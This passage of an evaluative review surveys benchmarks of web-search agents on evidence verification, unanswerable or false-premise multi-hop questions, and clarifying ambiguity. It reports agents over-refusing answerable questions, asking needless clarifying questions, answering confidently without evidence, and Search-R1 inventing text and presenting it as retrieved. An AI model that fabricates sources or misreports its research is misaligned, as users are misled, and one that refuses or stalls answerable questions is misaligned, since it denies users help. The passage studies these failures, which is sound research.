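5. A checking model reads those pages. If they support the claims and the claims support the answer, the search ends. Otherwise the agent gets feedback and continues.

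A check like this should have caught the error about *Winds of the Pampas*, because the agent would have had to cite a page for the claim that Pappier directed the film.

*Demystifying Deep Search* describes EvidenceLoop as refusing to answer when its verification is incomplete. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 20% to 25%, but Good Refusal F1 fell from 18.81% to 17.98%. The counts used to calculate these scores show a much larger change in behaviour.

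| | Right | Wrong | Refused, knowledge sufficient | Refused, knowledge missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 40 | 120 | 29 | 11 |
| With EvidenceLoop | 50 | 138 | 4 | 8 |

On its own, DeepSeek-R1 refused more often when it had the knowledge to answer than when it didn't. The EvidenceLoop workflow nearly eliminated this over-refusal, but it also made the agent answer far more often, and the extra answers were wrong more often than right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score would fall from −0.40 to −0.44.

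The workflow's last step is a likely reason for the few refusals. If no answer has passed the check after the final round, the workflow doesn't refuse but has another copy of the model try to work out an answer from everything in the store.

Verification may not explain much of the gain in accuracy either, because EvidenceLoop also gives the agent several attempts, while the plain model gets one. On a later version of DeepSeek-R1, the full workflow raised Knowledge Utilisation F1 from 16.36% to 25.00%, and the workflow without verification raised it to 23.46%.

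### Answering before the evidence is in

WebDetective judges an agent's knowledge once, over the whole attempt. SeekBench, the benchmark that Shao and colleagues built, judges the evidence at every step, which makes it possible to see whether an agent answered too soon. Each set of search results gets one point if it is clear, meaning that it isn't vague and doesn't mix up several subjects, and one point if it is sufficient, meaning that it probably contains the answer to the query. The total is the evidence state:

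- 0 is poor evidence, neither clear nor sufficient.
- 1 is partial evidence, either clear or sufficient.
- 2 is good evidence, both clear and sufficient.

Three experts labelled 190 trajectories to develop the scheme. GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels agreed fairly well with theirs, then labelled 28,493 trajectories from seven question sets, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained with reinforcement learning.

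| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Same, with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Agents answer more accurately when they wait for better evidence. The trained agents' answers were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence. Search-R1 was the least likely to answer early, but it was also the most likely to give no answer when it had good evidence.

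Shao and colleagues conclude that training taught the agents to match their answers to the evidence. The first column doesn't establish this, because an agent that finds good evidence more often will score better on it even if its judgement hasn't changed. They also report in an appendix that trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of trajectories, but they don't reconcile this with the average of 35.3% in the main results. The comparison between agents is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

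A more basic problem for multi-hop questions is that SeekBench rates each result against the agent's query instead of the user's question. The agent that asked about *Winds of the Pampas* last searched for Pappier's birthplace. A page giving it would count as good evidence for that query, so SeekBench could class the answer "Shanghai" as well timed. Similarly, once an agent has learned that Chad is Kane's brother, its evidence counts as "good", although it would be far too early to name their father. This may help explain why even answers given with good evidence were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

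Shao and colleagues also measured how often the agents' reasoning steps were grounded in what they had retrieved. The model with examples in its prompt did best, with 27% of its steps grounded on average. The figure is low partly because the labelling rules count a step as ungrounded if it contains only a plan and no factual claim. The trained agents did worse under the same rules, even though most of them gave better answers.

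An agent can also reach the right answer despite ignoring its evidence. In one trajectory, ReSearch had to say who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a passage naming Jack Dee as the winner, but wrote that it still had to find out who had won and kept searching before it answered "Jack Dee".

### Memory offered as research

An agent that already suspects the answer can use search just to confirm it. This works well while its memory is right, but its score on a benchmark of older facts will then overstate its search ability. *LiveBrowseComp* removed the tools to test memory alone, and MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models had tools, more than half of each model's queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved.

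In one experiment, researchers used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, removed every document that supported the right answer, and left the search tool working. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools (again counting the best of four attempts), but only 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this drop as agents being distracted by useless results, and argues that a robust agent would have kept its plausible answer.

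But without tools, the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain, while with tools, their default instructions were to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. Some agents may have searched, found nothing and declined to answer, as the evidence standard requires. The results count only right answers, so they don't show how much of the drop came from refusals rather than new errors.

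So that agents could not answer from memory, the same team wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. They drew on databases of news, films, games, software flaws, sports results and earthquakes, and filtered out anything widely reported. One question describes a film by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary from March 2026. Checkers dropped a question if they found older pages that could replace all of the recent ones.

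Without tools, every model got less than 2% right. With tools, the 11 models' average scores ranged from 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) to 43.2% (GPT 5.4), which was 13.8 to 35.8 points below their BrowseComp scores. People who tried both sets solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of the new set, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. DeepSeek v3.2's score dropped the least. It had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but beat five of the others on recent facts.

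*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found much the same with a newer model and questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 got 46.2% of the English questions right with tools and 9.0% without. Some of the answers marked wrong may be due to faults in the test, since about 12% of the questions in a manually checked sample had a problem with their evidence or wording.

Neither test shows how often a false memory leads to a confident answer, because both report accuracy without separating wrong answers from refusals. A model can also score low because it runs out of tool calls. At its highest reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 16.5% of the English EvoBrowseComp questions right and exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls on 75.5%. If none of the attempts that exceeded the limit counted as correct, it gave wrong answers within the limit on at most 8% of questions.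 At a lower effort setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% of questions and got 34.5% right.

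## Questions that have no valid answer

An agent can't answer some questions however well it searches, because nobody knows the fact, a premise is false or a needed detail is missing. Searching could help the agent notice the problem. For example, a page reporting that an athlete has retired contradicts a question about his current team. Searching could also mislead the agent, because a search engine nearly always returns something that looks usable in an answer.

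Language models struggle with such questions even without search. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Larger models did almost no better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning cut refusals by 24% on average. The reasoning models often wrote down their doubts but still gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in newer models. The effect may depend on the kind of question, however. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found reasoning models 2–11% more accurate than other models on questions with built-in assumptions, though they still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions.

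*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 multi-hop questions with hidden false premises. One is about which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games, and no Iranian won that class. Models chose between three names and "I do not know", which was always the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 46% of the time, and the other five models chose it 5% to 29% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

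### The same questions with and without search

To measure the effect of search, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues ran nine models on OverSearchQA with and without a search tool. They had matched each of the 594 unanswerable questions with an answerable one of similar wording and length. For example, they paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with a question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. This matching makes it harder for a model to score well by refusing anything that sounds odd. The team also removed questions that a search might make answerable, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive when the question was written.

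With up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. Correct refusals on the unanswerable ones fell from an average of 53.6% to 47.7% across the nine models. The published average without search is 54.7%, which doesn't match the models' individual scores. Hermes3-3B, a very small model, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% and accounts for more than half of the drop. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, although one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

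For those eight models, the effect of searching also depends on why the question has no answer. With search, correct refusals fell by about four points when the question had a false premise (67.8% to 64.1%) or lacked a detail (27.1% to 23.2%), but not when the answer was unknown (63.1% to 63.5%). Searching therefore makes most of these models slightly worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Their trouble with missing details is a much larger problem, with or without a search tool.

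A search can lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise have rightly refused. Asked which two dragons a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini replied without searching that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are real lizards, as animals that can eat a cotton rat. Kimi-K2 first declined to give coordinates for Atlantis because nobody has shown that the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania. In both cases, the model found text about a real thing that resembled the imaginary one and based its answer on the real thing.

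Six of the models searched both Wikipedia and the live web. They were slightly more accurate on the web (72.3% against 71.4%) but correctly refused less often (46.5% against 50.2%). Xie, Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the web's mixed signals make it harder to tell that a question is unanswerable. The web also probably contains proposed answers to almost any question, even one with no valid answer.

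### The cost of searching too long

Searching also costs money. Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the team's measure of cost per correct response described earlier, doubled on average with search, from 382 to 765.

The true increase is probably larger, because the measure seems to underestimate the cost of a search. The team based its weights on GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million generated tokens and a search price of $5 per thousand queries. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens, but the measure counts it as 500.

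The team then varied the maximum number of search turns for one model, o4-mini, which used its built-in search tool. "Overall correct" is the average of its accuracy on answerable questions and its refusal rate on unanswerable ones.

| Maximum search turns | Overall correct | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

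All of the gain in the overall score came within three turns. Raising the limit to 19 nearly doubled the cost again and slightly lowered the score. Between no search and 19 turns, correct refusals fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Given the overall scores, accuracy on answerable questions must have risen from 62.5% to about 74%.

A limit on searches is crude, since some questions need more than others. To estimate how many searches a question needed, the researchers took attempts that had ended correctly and made the model answer after fewer searches. Six models had used an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70%. This probably overstates the waste, because a model that guessed right early counts as having searched enough, even though it lacked the evidence to confirm its answer. But the calculation leaves out failed attempts, and for most models,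 answering an unanswerable question used more resources than any other outcome.

### Pages that expose the flaw

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues argue that agents answer these questions partly because written sources record what people know far more often than what they don't. In their analysis, GPT-4o-mini classified only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions as giving a reason to refuse, for instance by contradicting a premise. The table groups the questions by how many of their retrieved documents gave such a reason, and shows results averaged across six models.

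| Documents that gave a reason to refuse | Correct refusals | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 16–20% |
| Some, up to half | 50% | 36–57% |
| More than half | 76% | 72–84% |
| All | 92% | 89–99% |

The pattern is strong, but it is a correlation, and the questions differ from row to row. Many pages describe Atlantis as a legend, and a model probably knows that anyway. No page is likely to point out that "Who was playing when the shooting started?" doesn't specify which shooting. Questions with missing details are the hardest to refuse and perhaps also the least likely to retrieve a page that warns of the problem. That would produce much of this pattern even if the documents had no influence.

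For each question, the team also generated ten artificial documents explaining why the information was unavailable, and added them to the collection that the models searched. Correct refusals rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The search tool may seldom have returned these documents, so the small increase doesn't show that they have little effect on a model that reads them. Placing them directly in the search results would have been a better test.

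*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests a more direct signal: the search tool itself tells the agent that its index contains no answer. The questions have answers, but the researchers removed the passages containing them from the index. Three of the seven agents, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, generally followed the signal and refused to answer. Their made-up answers fell by 84%, with no loss of accuracy on questions that the index could answer. Among the wordings tested, a direct instruction worked best and an explanation second best. A bare code did about as well as an empty list of results, and a mild warning did not help.

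The other agents ignored the signal. Search-R1 invented text and presented it as retrieved, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered from memory. Answering from memory violates the evidence standard, but it may have produced correct answers, since these questions have them. A question about a dragon-eating rat would be a harder test because it has no correct answer to remember. The method also needs a search tool that can detect gaps in its index.

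### What a prompt can do

Changing the prompt worked better than adding documents. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues compared three approaches on OverSearchQA, again with six models. In the first, the prompt included a warning that the question might be unanswerable and an instruction to say "I don't know" in that case. The second used the same warning with five worked examples. In the third, the model classified the question as answerable or not before trying to answer it.

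| Prompt | Accuracy, answerable questions | Correct refusals, unanswerable questions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning and examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Separate check first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

All three prompts raised correct refusals by at least ten points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two. The net effect depends on the share of a user's questions that are unanswerable, *u*. The prompt with examples gains 13.2*u* points and loses 1.8(1 − *u*), so it increases the total number of correct responses when *u* is above 12%. Half of OverSearchQA's questions are unanswerable, so its results overstate the benefit for a user who rarely asks such questions. A user for whom a false answer is worse than a missing one would still benefit at a lower share.

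The effects also differ widely between models, which the averages do not show. The simple warning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 5.5 points, while the separate check did not lower it. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the warning raised correct refusals by 16.3 points and accuracy by half a point. The gains from the worked examples may be smaller on other kinds of questions, because some of the examples, such as those about the capital of the moon and the US president in 2050, closely resemble the test questions.

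### A flaw inside a chain

Many of the flaws in OverSearchQA's questions are visible in the question itself, such as the assumption that tigers lay eggs. In a multi-hop question, the agent may have to resolve several valid hops before it can detect the flaw. To test this, Xie, Sun and colleagues built HopRefusalBench, a set of 889 questions with the flaw at the start, middle or end of the chain.

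| Position | Questions | What one question asks | The flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 216 | The most valuable sports team in the league that Bo Jackson currently plays in | Jackson retired in the 1990s |
| Middle | 231 | The official language of the country that will host the 2050 Olympics | Nobody knows the host |
| End | 442 | The release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica* | Isaac Newton had no pop hits |

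The actual questions are more roundabout than these summaries. The question about 2050, for instance, identifies the Olympics only as the competition that Eritrea first entered at the Sydney Games. Of the 889 questions, 486 have a false premise, 317 have an unknown answer and 86 lack a detail. Each of these causes occurs in all three positions.

The Newton question gives an example of a failure the benchmark can detect. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough to identify Newton and to show that a pop hit didn't fit him, but the agent continued for another 15,248 tokens. It connected Isaac Newton with the singer Olivia Newton-John and answered with the release date of her song "Magic", 23 May 1980. An agent that stopped after the first search and explained that Newton recorded no pop songs would have passed.

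A judge model sorts each attempt into one of four main outcomes:

- Correct refusal: the agent declines, corrects the question or asks for clarification, and gives the right reason.
- Faulty refusal: the agent declines for a wrong or vague reason, or because it couldn't complete an earlier hop that was sound.
- Answer through the flaw: the agent answers as if the question were valid.
- Search exhaustion: the agent uses up its searches and returns nothing.

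The test conditions affect how much can be concluded from the results. The ten models could make eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers switched off the models' extended thinking modes and did not tell them in the prompt that they could refuse. A short warning added ten points to correct refusals on OverSearchQA, so a developer could probably get better results with little effort. Each model attempted each question only once with search and once without.

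| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, search | Answered through the flaw, no search | Answered through the flaw, search | Search exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
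| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |
| Average of all ten | 33.1% | 23.0% | 60.6% | 43.8% | 31.2% |

The best agent, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, correctly refused only 42.9% of the questions, and it was the only one that did better with search than without. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both did badly, but a user would see very different failures. GPT-5.4 gave a false answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions, while Qwen3.6-27B returned nothing for more than half.

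Search lowered the share of correct refusals for nine of the ten models, and Xie, Sun and colleagues conclude that it destabilises them. But it also lowered the share of false answers for eight models. Most of the change comes from exhaustion, where an attempt ends without a response, which can't happen without a search tool. Among the attempts that did end in a response, the share of correct refusals averages 33.2% across the ten models, almost the same as without search.

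That comparison isn't entirely fair, because agents run out of searches more often on longer chains, and the remaining questions may be easier. For Kimi-K2.6, the rate rose from 15.5% on two-step questions to 63.3% on five-step ones. Still, the agents more often keep looking for something that doesn't exist until their searches run out, and the results give little reason to think that searching usually leads them to answer. With a larger search budget, some of those attempts might have ended in a refusal and others in a false answer.

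### Refusals lost and gained

Searching changes individual outcomes far more than it changes the totals. Xie, Sun and colleagues report that, depending on the model, search overturned 20% to 67% of the correct refusals given without it and turned 4% to 17% of the other responses into correct refusals. These two rates aren't directly comparable because, without search, each model had more failures than correct refusals.

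Without search, GPT-5.4 correctly refused 28.5% of the questions. With search, it no longer refused 36.4% of those, a loss of 10.4 percentage points, but it correctly refused 9.9% of the other 71.5%, a gain of 7.1 points. The net loss was 3.3 points. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lost 8.4 points and gained 9.9, while Qwen3.6-27B lost 23.2 and gained 4.9.

The Bo Jackson question is one of the losses. Without search, Kimi-K2.5 pointed out that Jackson no longer plays. After seven searches, it found that he was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated that as playing for them, and named the most valuable team in their league. However, each model ran only once in each condition, so some responses may have differed by chance. Running each model twice without search would have shown how many refusals change between identical runs.

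### Where and why the chain breaks

All ten models did best when the flaw came at the end. On average, they correctly refused 32% of those questions, compared with 17% when the flaw came at the start and 11% when it was in the middle. A flaw at the end leaves the agent with nothing else to look up. When the flaw comes earlier, the agent can pursue the later hops as if the broken one had an answer.

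Correct refusal also varied by cause, averaging 30% for false premises, 17% for unknown answers and 6% for missing details. The mix of causes can't explain why questions with a flaw in the middle, which had the lowest score, were so much harder than those with a flaw at the end, because false premises make up 59% of both groups. It could have distorted comparisons with questions that have a flaw at the start, where false premises make up only 41%.

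A retrieved page can directly contradict a false premise, but it can't easily show that nobody knows something. When a question is missing a detail, the agent tends to fill it in from whatever it finds. The 6% figure deserves some caution because it rests on only 86 questions and the grading can be harsh. One question was what criteria "we" had to meet when "we" adopted the euro instead of the pound. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B took "we" to mean the United Kingdom, corrected the premise that it had adopted the euro, and then explained the criteria. The judge counted this as answering through the flaw because the agent never asked who "we" were, but many users would have found the reply helpful.

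Faulty questions may also lower the scores slightly, since about 10% of the questions checked manually failed the check. A bigger problem is that HopRefusalBench has no answerable questions. An agent could improve its score by refusing multi-hop questions more readily, and the benchmark would not show how many correct answers it lost as a result.

### Searching on after the flaw is visible

An agent can fail because it never notices the flaw in a question or because it notices and continues anyway. Xie, Sun and colleagues try to separate the two by having a judge find the first point in each finished attempt where the agent had enough evidence to refuse correctly. That evidence could be a retrieved document or the agent's own statement of the problem. The judge found such a point in 41% to 60% of finished attempts, depending on the model, but credited a retrieved document in only 2% to 32%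 of finished attempts, so the agents often had to notice the flaw without help from the search results.

Among attempts that did reach this point, the share in which the agent kept searching ranged from 11.6% for GPT-5.4 to 57.9% for Kimi-K2.5. These two models also produced the least and most further text, averaging 704 and 10,321 tokens. Some of this may be reasonable checking, but it is harder to defend searching on after a retrieved document has exposed the flaw and then answering as if the question were valid. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did this in 15.8% of the cases where a document exposed the flaw, and GLM-5.1 did so in 42.4%.

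The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is committing to a refusal, since 85% to 98% of the refusals gave the right reason. GLM-5.1, for example, refused only 125 times but was right about the flaw in 123 of those. This is weak evidence, because an agent that missed the flaw would usually have answered or kept searching instead of refusing. The agents that answered after a document had exposed the flaw are better evidence, though they may not have understood what the document meant for the question.

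*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) more directly separates judging evidence from acting on it. Its agents often judged the evidence they retrieved to be useless and then queried again. The researchers tested whether the agents kept querying because they lacked information about when to stop. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when given permission to answer without evidence, but regardless of what it had found. When told their budget, three small models answered at the deadline, whether that was eight actions or sixteen. When the researchers enforced a stopping rule instead, the agents answered at the same point under both budgets.

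Enforcing a search limit could prevent some wasted searches and the empty responses that follow. It wouldn't necessarily produce more refusals, because an agent forced to stop may still give a false answer. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches on HopRefusalBench, but when search was available, it answered flawed questions instead of rejecting them more often than any other model.

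## Ambiguous questions and asking the user

When a question lacks a detail, the user can often supply it, so an agent can ask instead of answering or refusing. Agents seldom responded correctly to such questions on HopRefusalBench and OverSearchQA.

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) separates asking from refusing by whether the user could supply the missing information. Someone who wants the capital of Georgia knows which Georgia they mean, so the agent can ask. No user knows which country will host the 2050 Olympics, so the agent should refuse. An agent can also answer an ambiguous question without asking, by assuming the most likely reading or answering every reading.

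### When asking is worth the interruption

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should weigh what it expects to gain from asking a question against the user's effort in replying. Suppose a user asks which actors from the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award. Several films have that title, and the agent estimates an 80% chance that the user means the 1995 crime film. Suppose also that the user loses 10 minutes if the answer is wrong, 1 minute if they have to reply to a question, and 5 minutes if the agent refuses, because they have to look elsewhere. The table gives the expected minutes lost for each choice, first for this case and then with one or two things changed.

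| Situation | Guess | Ask | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 1 | 5 | Ask |
| The leading reading is 95% likely | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | Guess |
| All readings have the same answer | 0 | 1 | 5 | Guess |
| The user is away for an hour | 2 | 61 | 5 | Guess |
| An error costs 60 minutes, and the user doesn't know which film it is | 12 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 5 | Refuse |

If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking beats guessing when

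cost of a question < (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong answer

where *p* is the probability of the leading reading. In the example, the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 90%. If it guesses, it should say which film it assumed, since that costs the user almost nothing and makes a wrong guess easy to spot.

A wrong reading tends to do more harm in a multi-hop question, because every later hop depends on it. It may also be harder to notice in a long report, since long reports are difficult to verify (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026).

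Rules of this kind have worked well outside web search. Dong and colleagues' rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in tests on medical diagnosis, flight booking, online shopping and the game 20 Questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that a similar method satisfied users' preferences 56–59% of the time with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which managed 44%. The method also did about 6% better than always asking.

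But the calculation needs an honest *p*. An agent that is wrongly 99% sure of its reading will hardly ever ask.

### Agents that could ask but rarely did

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether search agents ask the user when they need to. For each of 210 questions, annotators paired an obscure answer with a similar but better-known one. They wrote the question using only features the two share, and kept the distinguishing features as hidden context.

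One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 miles an hour while the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which players whip a plastic puck down a 300-metre field and defenders block it with wooden boards, but the description also sounds like baseball. The annotators checked that the first five pages of Google results didn't settle any of the questions. They also revised any question that at least two of three models could answer without asking the user.

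The agent has ten rounds. In each round, it can search, ask a yes-or-no question or give its answer. GPT-4o simulates the user and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" based on the hidden context. The table shows accuracy for four of the models under different conditions.

| Model | Search only | Ask only | Search and ask | Full context given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
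| OpenAI o3 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |

GPT-5 scored highest, at 13.7%, among 17 models that could both search and ask questions. None of the eight models tested in every condition did better with both tools than when they could only ask questions. Having the search tool seems to have led them to ask less. They had room to ask more; GPT-5, for example, used an average of only 4.3 of its ten rounds.

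Deng and colleagues tested whether asking more would help by requiring agents to ask the user a minimum number of questions before answering. On 50 test questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% at best and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 10% to 24%, though with so few test questions these smaller gains could be chance. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, which already asked more readily than any other model, fell from 8% to between 2% and 6%.

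Deng and colleagues attribute the gap in performance between models that can ask freely and models given the full context to overconfidence. There is good evidence that GPT-5 was overconfident. Its calibration error was 69 points, and if nearly all of that was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 82%. It gave 70.5% of its wrong answers after asking few or no questions.

Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, however, because even when GPT-5 was forced to ask questions, it scored well below the 68% it reached with full context. Some of the remaining gap comes from asking the wrong questions. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions and ran three searches, all about hockey-like features, then answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence. The yes-or-no format also limits what an agent can learn, but GPT-5 still scored only 25.7%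 when the simulated user could reply freely.

InteractComp also makes guessing look worse than it usually is. Its questions are designed so that the right answer is always the obscure one, which means an agent that picks the most likely reading is always wrong. In ordinary use, many people who described such a sport would mean baseball.

### Ambiguity in the middle of a chain

Newer models also ask too little. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, introduce DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-hop questions with 463 ambiguities. They began with clear questions and made one, two or three hops in each ambiguous, in four ways:

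| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 38% | An award-winning work by the company Pathea Games, which has two |
| Factual inaccuracy | 27% | The "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname that replaces "Land of Windmills" |
| Version | 24% | A match in March or April in which a certain footballer came on as a substitute, which he did twice |
| Criteria | 11% | The "top three" beer festivals, which could mean the world's or China's |

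The invented nickname is a false premise, but one the agent can fix by asking about it. The simulated user then admits to misremembering and gives the right nickname. An agent that refused would be right that the question is flawed, but less helpful than one that asked.

The agent answers one hop at a time. If it asks for the right missing information, a user simulated by Gemini 3 Flash gives it a clue, such as the name of the award that the game won. A wrong answer ends the attempt. In real use, though, an agent that picked the wrong Pathea game could go on to find its publisher and the publisher's other games without any sign that it had made a mistake.

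Even the "neutral" prompt told agents to ask the user if searching couldn't identify a single answer. Tasks contained 2.2 ambiguities on average, but ten models averaged only 0.55 questions per task, though some attempts ended before the agent reached every ambiguity. With a stronger prompt, which warned that the questions were usually ambiguous and told agents to ask whenever two or more candidates fit, the average rose to 1.05 questions and accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%.

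The additional questions were about as relevant as the original ones. Under both prompts, when agents asked a question, it was about the right missing information roughly 90% of the time. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, likewise found that agents phrase their questions well but often fail to notice that they need to ask.

Better prompting recovers only part of the accuracy lost to ambiguity. A stronger prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 40.8% to 53.1%, still below the 81.0% it scored on unambiguous questions. The same prompt didn't improve Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy.

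Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous hops that nine of the models all reached:

| Behaviour | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Researchers have concluded that searching repeatedly instead of asking the user often works worse than guessing straight away. The difference is small, and agents probably search longest at the hardest hops, so the extra searches may have done no harm. Asking has a much larger advantage, but this is partly due to the test's design, because the user always knows the missing detail and annotators had checked that it identifies the answer.

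Real users may have forgotten the detail or remember it wrongly. The questions are mostly Chinese, so the rates may differ in other languages. A model is also an imperfect stand-in for a user. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 9% of the simulated user's replies contradicted the task. Agents that received a contradictory reply averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for those that received other replies.

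### Answering every reading

An agent can answer each interpretation of an ambiguous question separately instead of guessing which one the user meant or interrupting to ask. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 3,600 multi-hop questions. Half of them contain a name shared by several things, and these ambiguous questions have 3.3 interpretations on average. One asks which films were directed by a cast member of *City of God*, the title of both a 2002 Brazilian film and a 2011 Indian one. A complete answer lists the films directed by members of either cast.

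| GPT-5's results | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed answers that were right | 93% | 91% |
| Share of right answers that it listed | 71% | 48% |
| Questions with a complete and correct list | 21% | 13% |

GPT-5 seldom listed a wrong answer, but it left out more than half of the right ones when a name was ambiguous, so a user who took its list as complete would be misled. Prompting GPT-5 to work out the possible readings before answering raised the share of right answers it found by 13 percentage points, but barely increased the number of complete lists.

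Answering every possible reading of a question works well when only one name is ambiguous and the answers are short. It quickly becomes impractical when a question has several ambiguous hops, because three such hops with three readings each produce 27 chains to search. Asking the user which reading they meant at the first hop would eliminate 18 of those chains.

### Needless questions

An agent that asks the user to clarify a question that is already clear causes much the same problem as one that over-refuses, because the user still has no answer and has to do more work to get one.

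InteractComp can't detect needless clarifying questions, because all its questions are ambiguous and an agent that always asked wouldn't be penalized. DeepAmbigQA doesn't test whether agents ask for clarification. DiscoBench does include clear hops, and a needless question there lowers the agent's score for detecting ambiguity. But it doesn't reduce accuracy, because the simulated user replies that nothing is ambiguous and lets the agent continue. Tao and colleagues also don't report a separate rate of needless questions.

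PassiveQA directly measures whether a model chooses to answer, ask for clarification or refuse. Baidya trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to choose among the three. Its F1 scores were 71% for answering, 63% for refusing and only 33% for asking. In one error, the model asked for clarification even though a contract already settled whether a company could share confidential information with its employees.

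The low score for asking may be due as much to the labels as to the model. Many of the "ask" labels come from a collection of conversations that marks topics worth following up, and a topic can be worth following up even when the question is clear. In one training example, a user wants to know how an album sold, and the response labeled correct asks the user to specify the album's sales performance.

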